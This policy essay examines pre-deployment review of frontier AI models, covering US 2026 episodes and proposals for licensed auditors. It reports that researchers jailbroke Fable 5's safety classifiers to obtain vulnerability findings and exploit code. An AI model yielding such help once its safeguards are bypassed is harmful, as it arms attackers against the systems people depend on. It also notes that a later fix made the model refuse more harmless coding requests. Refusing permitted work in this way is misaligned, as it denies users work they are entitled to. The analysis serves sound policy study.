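# Keeping Pre-Deployment Review of Frontier AI Focused and Timely

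## How review before release works and how it can go wrong

In pre-deployment review, an outside body examines a product or project before its maker releases or begins it. In the United States, new drugs, experiments on people and large construction projects have gone through some form of this review for half a century or more. In the past few years, governments have also started to examine frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time of their release. Their main worry is that such a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems on a large scale.

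Supporters of review before release argue that some harms are hard to reverse, and that a company that stands to profit from a launch is a poor judge of its own product. Critics fear mission creep, in which the reviewer's work grows beyond the harms it was set up to prevent. They also fear unaccountable delay, in which a product is held up without a published standard, a stated reason, a time limit or a way to challenge the delay. How seriously to take either concern depends a good deal on the kind of review.

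### What happens when the reviewer has not decided

Review systems differ most in their default rule: what happens if the reviewer has not decided when its time runs out.

An approval gate is a review that keeps a product off the market until the reviewer consents. The term also covers cases where the law doesn't require consent but nobody could practically go ahead without it. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the release is delayed. A queue forms if the reviewer has too few staff, and a reviewer who is unsure can always ask for one more study.

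Under notification with a waiting period, the maker files its papers, waits a fixed number of days and then proceeds unless the reviewer objects. American drug companies, for example, may begin clinical trials 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives their application, unless the agency orders a hold. Because the reviewer has to find a reason to stop a product before the deadline, having too few staff means that some products go out with very little review.

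A body that can test a model but has no power to block its release has less leverage. It tells the developer, and perhaps the public, what it found, and the developer decides what to do. Release is the default whatever the result, and the real deadline for testing is the launch date, which the developer picks.

In practice, one of these kinds of review can work like another. An approval system is in effect a notification system if the reviewer's silence for 60 days counts as consent. If the reviewer in a notification system can pause the waiting period whenever it wants more information, the developer has to wait for permission, as it would under an approval system. Even testing without a veto can effectively become an approval requirement, for example if a developer believes it would lose government contracts by launching over the tester's objections.

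### Three older systems

Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1972 the press revealed that US Public Health Service doctors had observed syphilis in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years while withholding treatment. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. A board now has to approve most research on human subjects before it starts, weighing the risks and checking how the researchers will obtain consent. Each board has at least five members, mostly from the university or hospital doing the research, though one must be an outsider. The institution's leaders cannot overrule a board's refusal.

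The FDA began reviewing new drugs after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poison. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the file incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period, until reports arrived that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no one could sell a new drug until the agency's staff had approved it, on evidence that it was both safe and effective. That requirement still applies.

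President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970, after the January 1969 oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, California. It covers federal agencies' actions, including permits and funding for private projects, and the agency that wants to act does the review itself. NEPA fits the categories badly because it gives no one a veto but still causes delay. An agency must study environmental effects but doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. It can't act until the study is complete, and opponents can sue over the study's quality, so projects awaiting approval are delayed by default.

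### The new AI bodies and laws

Most government systems for reviewing AI fall well short of requiring approval. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's page under the centre's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out its mandate, which directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and includes no power to hold back a release. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, kept early federal access to models voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and has tested models jointly with CAISI, at least once before release, according to NIST's list of the centre's news.

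California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) follows the same template, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission that they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it may pose.

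None of these laws fits the notification model either, because none requires a developer to wait between filing and release. In California, a developer may publish its report when it releases the model. On paper, New York comes closest to blocking release, since a large developer may not deploy a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody at the state office judges the model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors in Illinois check whether a company has kept to its own framework. They do so once a year, whatever the release schedule. The EU's strongest tool works mainly after release, since the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

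The preference for disclosure is deliberate, at least in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which regulating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. In response, SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to publish the evidence, and gives public bodies some means to check it. The drawback is that a false or careless assessment may come to light only after the model is in use.

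### Four complaints that people run together

Critics who call a review system bloated may mean that its purpose has widened, its standard has become stricter, the wait has grown, or nobody can hold it to account. Each of these can occur without the others, and some are not always faults.

The state laws' purpose is limited to catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the EU's code of practice for AI developers also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. That purpose is much broader, but the drafters included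 it openly from the start, so it is a policy choice rather than mission creep. The broader purpose also adds no waiting period.

A stricter standard requires more proof about the same harm. For example, a tester that used to accept a written exam as evidence that a model could not help with a biological weapon might now require a laboratory trial with novices. The review's purpose is still the same. The review may well take longer as a result, but reviews also slow down for more ordinary reasons, such as half the staff leaving.

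Accountability is a separate matter again. CAISI has a fairly narrow mandate and cannot delay anyone, yet it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. A reviewer could take two years, perhaps far too long, and still be more accountable if it published its criteria, gave written reasons and allowed appeals, because the people it held up would know what it required and where to complain.

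These two problems need different remedies, because a deadline does not correct a reviewer that has taken on new aims, and a legal limit on its aims will not clear a backlog.

### Why a reviewer may lean towards caution

A reviewer can make a false approval, which releases something that turns out to be harmful, or a false delay, which holds back something that would have been safe and useful. Both can kill people. The victims of a false approval can be identified and often have lawyers, but people who die because a good product came late usually can't be identified, even by their own families. Newspapers and legislators can point to the victims of a false approval, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to wait.

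A hypothetical example shows how delaying every product can cause more deaths than it prevents. Of 100 new products, 2 are harmful, and each of those would kill 20 people. A one-year delay gives the reviewer time to catch both. But the other 98 products are good, and delaying each of them by a year leads to one death. Delay therefore saves 40 lives and loses 98, for a net loss of 58. Yet the reviewer would face an inquiry over the 40 deaths if it released everything at once, while nobody would connect the 98 deaths from delay to its decision.

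Different numbers make caution the right choice:

| Invented case | Lives saved by delay | Lives lost to delay | Net effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay; each harmful product kills 20 | 40 | 98 | 58 lost |
| One-year delay; each harmful product kills 200 | 400 | 98 | 302 saved |
| One-month delay that still catches both; each kills 20 | 40 | about 8 | about 32 saved |

The general condition is short. Let *h* be the number of harmful products, *d* the deaths each would cause, and *q* the share of them that the review catches. Let *g* be the number of good products, *c* the lives lost per good product per year of waiting, and *t* the length of the delay in years. Delay saves lives on balance when

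*q* × *h* × *d* > *g* × *c* × *t*.

Suppose 2 products are harmful and 98 are good, and a review delays them all by a year but catches both harmful ones. The break-even point is then 49 deaths per harmful product. If the review catches only one of the two, the break-even point doubles to 98.

A reviewer motivated only by avoiding blame considers only the left side of that inequality. It would delay release in all three rows of the table, and would be right to do so in two of them. It would also have little reason to prefer the one-month review to the one-year review, and would choose the longer one if the extra eleven months offered any chance of catching something more. We can predict from the blame argument that reviewers will wait too long when delay is harmful, but we can't conclude that a given wait is too long, because a reviewer with balanced incentives might also be slow when a single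 mistake could kill thousands.

### Pressures towards haste

The blame argument also leaves out the pressure for quick approval. A delayed AI model mainly hurts its developer, an easily identified company with lobbyists and a launch date. Through industry capture, a regulator can come to serve the firms it oversees, and lawmakers face the same pressure. New York's RAISE bill at first required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that this requirement met "fierce opposition" and was not in the signed text. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

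Political pressure for speed can have the same effect even when no company asks for it. The Trump administration has made winning the AI race against China its main AI policy goal, and a reviewer inside such a government has to consider that they could be blamed for slowing the country down. According to ABC News, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that this could lead the centre to tone down its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

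The asymmetry of blame may also be weaker for AI than for drugs. If a model gives a little help to a thousand hackers, few of their victims will trace the damage to the model, let alone to whoever tested it. A single spectacular attack would be more likely to bring blame on the testers.

Drift towards caution is therefore a hypothesis to test against each review system's record. Longer waits alone would not confirm it, because reviewers should take more time over more dangerous products. The evidence would be stronger if waits kept growing without preventing more harm.

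## How the US government reviewed AI models in 2026

The US government began testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, a small Commerce Department testing centre, later renamed CAISI, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

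The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

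On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, described a much stronger system. He said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, that would require developers to prove such models safe and get approval before releasing them.

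The eventual order was far milder. It gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials had spent weeks fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21 but called it off over concerns that the text could hurt American competitiveness. President Trump signed the order in private on June 2.

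### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the review of models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models perform advanced cyber operations, and to set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

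The designation depends only on a model's cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may also choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

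The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, so a developer could keep to the 30-day window and still wait months for a general launch. But the order gives the government no way to extend the window, so under its terms the developer can go ahead even if the testers have not finished by day 30.

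Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Under Section 5, agencies keep whatever powers they already hold under other laws, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. The Commerce Department used one of those other laws ten days after the signing.

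### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had also told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new order, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

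Researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

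Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release.

Lutnick acted under export control law, not under the executive order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement applies immediately, with no public notice or comment period, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Lutnick's action was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company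 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

It is unclear whether the law extends that far. When a user abroad types a question into Fable 5, the user gets text back, but the model stays on a server. Export control experts told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions about this use of the government's powers, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) called a significant new application.

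The letter also needed fewer signatures than an ordinary licensing decision. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. A company can generally appeal an export control decision, but the appeal goes to Kessler, as under secretary. The 2018 act also shields such decisions from most of the usual ways of challenging an agency in court.

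### What each side said about the suspension

Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials explained their reasons afterwards, mostly through the press.

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. The official said the company had dismissed the government's first warnings and had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations officials had set before the launch. The official added that the experience had destroyed trust. Officials also described a much more serious flaw than Anthropic did, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of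 the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When a questioner asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

If the officials were right about the flaw, acting quickly was reasonable. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A reliable way to get the same abilities out of Fable 5 would have made them available to anyone with an account.

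Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that they never refused to fix anything, and that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the company reran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

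The company argued that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's technical claims are specific enough for others to check, unlike those in the anonymous briefings, but the company had a large financial stake in the answer. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That seems to conflict with Kessler's reference to CAISI, though safeguards can be strong in general and still have one serious weakness.

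### How the models came back

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These users had waited 14 days. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after its users had gone 19 days without it.

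Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The cost was that Fable 5 refused more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also made several promises about future models:

- Government testers will get earlier access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
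- Anthropic will notify the government when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could already do the same. If both sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have debated the technique's severity using the same criteria.

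### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

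A source told Axios that the government's reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted assurance that models that capable had adequate safeguards. The source denied that the administration was intervening more heavily in general.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

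OpenAI also doubted that the model was as dangerous as the request implied. It judged that GPT-5.6 was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI said this kind of access process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, and should not become the long-term default. It still cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

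CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and the public release followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited release. Some of that delay might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had considered a staggered launch. The first government previews took place about a month before the limited release, so officials had roughly six weeks with the model before the public got it.

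The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is correct as a description of the executive order, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Secretary had forced a competitor's model off the market in one evening, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. In practice, the request worked much like an approval requirement, with no rules about what would satisfy the reviewer.

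### The unpublished framework

The order's framework was due on August 1. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from the big technology companies went through it at the White House on August 4, but the public did not get to see it.

Some of the policy's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said that it exempted open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The review would focus on the top American products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

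The case for checking models before release is strongest for open models, which were exempt. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open one once people have downloaded it. There were still reasons for the exemption. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, though Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon findings in Anthropic's tests. Many open models also come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to submit their work to the NSA, and the administration did not want to burden American firms so heavily that they lost the race with China.

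The standard was still secret in the autumn. On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* noted that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no set criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might help attackers. The need to keep the procedure or the rules for choosing trusted partners secret is less clear.

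### The dispute over British testing

Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and was offering it only to a set of US organisations.

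A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that these were American companies and that the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model". The reasoning is coherent, because a model that is good at finding security flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first, and the government wanted to use that time to fix flaws. But the policy meant that a second team of experienced testers, which had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards only months before, had to wait.

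Seventeen days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so the public got no more explanation for the reversal than for the request.

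### The position in December 2026

The testing centre got its new name, CAISSI, in the autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. His preferred term is "super intelligence".

The administration also announced an accord with industry that day. Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026). In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. On October 9 the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, firmer language than the administration had used before.

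Control over testing has moved towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited the heads of the two offices that had approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to those two men. The centre's director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

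The centre has begun to issue guidance again. By early December, NIST was accepting public comments, until February 22, 2027, on a draft about how to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft may make future tests more consistent, but it does not specify what result would lead the government to ask a developer for a delay.

| Episode | Published standard | Time limit | Stated reasons | Route of appeal |
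|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension (18 days) | None | None announced for the government; about 90 minutes for Anthropic to comply | No specifics in the letter; officials gave reasons later | Within the Commerce Department; very limited in court |
| GPT-5.6 staged release (13 days) | None | None announced | Through an unnamed source: "Mythos-like" capability | None; officially OpenAI was free to launch |
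| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Classified threshold; framework text not released | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; none after that | The order lets agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | None under the order |
| Request to hold models back from UK testers | None | Until the US had tested the model | Through an unnamed official: secure US systems first | None announced |

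## The case against approving AI models one by one

People who oppose approving each AI model before release disagree about what should happen instead. Some would rely on existing law, lawsuits and voluntary testing. Others accept that frontier models could cause a catastrophe and want regulation, but they would have auditors examine the company that builds the models and let it release each one without permission.

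### The argument for having no gate

In May, Kevin Hassett suggested that AI models should be "proven safe" like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded directly to his suggestion. The essay appeared in Out of Control, a newsletter whose writers had already criticised AI licensing in 2023. It relies heavily on estimates that slow drug approvals have killed thousands of people, but it also argues that AI is even less suited to this kind of review than drugs are.

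A company tests a drug for a specific use, so a trial can give a fairly clear answer. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Its developer can show that it didn't help with certain attacks in specific tests, but no number of tests can prove that it is safe in general. The essay raises the questions of what safety means here, who defines it and how long it takes to prove. A reviewer without good answers is safest refusing approval or asking for more tests, because few people will blame the reviewer for the delay.

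Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, predicted in late June that the government would say no to every developer until it had some safety standard. His prediction was too strong, since GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks later with no published standard. The argument is also much stronger against requiring that models be proven safe than against a narrower test that asks only whether a model makes attackers much more capable than existing tools do. Testers can measure that, if imperfectly.

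Delay also does some harm to safety, because it keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. *Out of Control* gives the examples of finding software vulnerabilities and improving hospitals' cybersecurity. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models last only 10 to 15 months. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison with new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years. These figures are weak evidence about AI review, because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, not just the regulator's part, and the reviews of AI models in 2026 took weeks.

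Holding a model back keeps it from attackers as well as defenders, so the argument that delay hurts defenders depends on what attackers already have. If attackers can download a model that is about as good, delay mostly hurts defenders. If the new model is far ahead, defenders gain most by getting it first. *Out of Control* accepts this and calls early access for cybersecurity defenders reasonable.

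The essay's other main objection is that large firms can bear the cost of approval most easily. They can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive a late launch, while startups, university labs and open-source developers often can't. On this view, requiring approval would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. This seems to be the weakest part of the case if the requirement covers only frontier models, because anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford compliance staff. The argument would be stronger if the legal threshold stayed fixed while computing got cheaper, since the rules would then apply to smaller developers.

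The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about political abuse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that officials with power over releases would probably punish companies they dislike, and that the risk is greater for a product that generates speech. He thinks the informal reviews of 2026 were worse than a formal "FDA for AI", which would at least have to publish reasons and allow appeals. He rejects the formal version too, but instead of leaving everything to the courts, he asks Congress for a law with clear limits that applies only to significant risks.

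### Why liability may not be enough

*Out of Control* does not address who should pay if a model causes harm. If models don't need approval before release, preventing harm depends heavily on liability, the duty to compensate people for damage. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous.

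The obvious objection is that compensation comes after the harm, and for a catastrophe it may not come at all, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and a release carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million. Even if the courts worked perfectly, the developer would have a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

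California's legislature tried to strengthen liability in 2024. SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general sue those that failed. The governor vetoed it. A law like that would make a developer's duties clearer, but it wouldn't give the developer more money to pay damages.

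Opponents of mandatory approval can reply that review before release also misses problems. Government testers helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but researchers found a way past them within days. Out of Control would also keep voluntary testing and "rapid response to concrete threats", so lawsuits would not be the only protection.

However, rapid response requires someone with the legal power to stop a model, and the June suspensions showed the problems that can arise without agreed rules for using it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, proposes some. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made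 new findings. No other federal power could be used for the same purpose. Someone who dislikes approval requirements could consistently support this power, because it would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

### Regulating the developer

Requiring approval for release also does not address what a company does with a model before then. Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in comments posted by Encode, an AI policy group, that many of the most concerning risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release would do nothing about those risks, she said, and would lengthen the period when only the company has access.

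*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a fuller case for regulating the company. It starts with the difficulty of deciding which models a law should cover. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for the next generation of systems. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

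Counting the computing operations is also difficult, because regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem but create a worse one by giving developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe alone might be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug maker's later actions usually can't make a drug that has already shipped more dangerous.

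The paper's sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Spending is easier to track than model design, and a high threshold spares small companies. Under this proposal, requirements for particular models could still apply, but as part of broader regulation of the company. The paper leaves open how strict that regulation should be, so it isn't necessarily an argument for light regulation.

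### How licensed auditors would work

In June 2026, Ball proposed that auditors do the checking, in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Hyperdimensional. He had already announced that he would join OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would examine, though he said the proposal was his own. He was also affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that calls such auditors "independent verification organizations". He therefore had ties to both sides of the proposed audits, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

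Under his plan, the government would license private auditors, possibly several with different specialties, such as cyber or biological risk. He prefers private auditors because they could pay technical experts more than the government does, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, including continuous audits run partly by AI. He also thinks other countries would trust private auditors more than a US agency.

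The auditors would first check whether a developer was following its own published safety framework. They would also examine how it controlled the use of its models to build more powerful ones. National security agencies could still test models for the threats they know best, but they would not act as the regulator.

A developer that passed would receive a certificate. Losing it could be very costly, depending on how Congress wrote the law:

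- If the certificate were mandatory, the largest developers could not operate without it.
- If it brought protection from some lawsuits, the developer would lose that protection.
- If the government bought models only from certified companies, the developer would lose federal sales.

Ball expects much of the pressure to get certified to come from the market, even if certification is voluntary. Banks and other regulated companies would probably avoid an uncertified developer, and insurers might refuse to cover it. His earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), proposed protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Because opponents of pre-deployment approval rely on such lawsuits as a remedy, this protection would weaken their alternative, and much would depend on the quality of the audits.

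Congress has considered two versions of the idea. The first is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The second, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July and sorted developers by both revenue and AI spending. It was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

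| Proposal | Who would face audits or review | What the reviewer would check | Approval before each release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's June 2026 plan | The largest AI developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework; internal use of AI to build AI | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | No |
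| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance, once a year | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | No |
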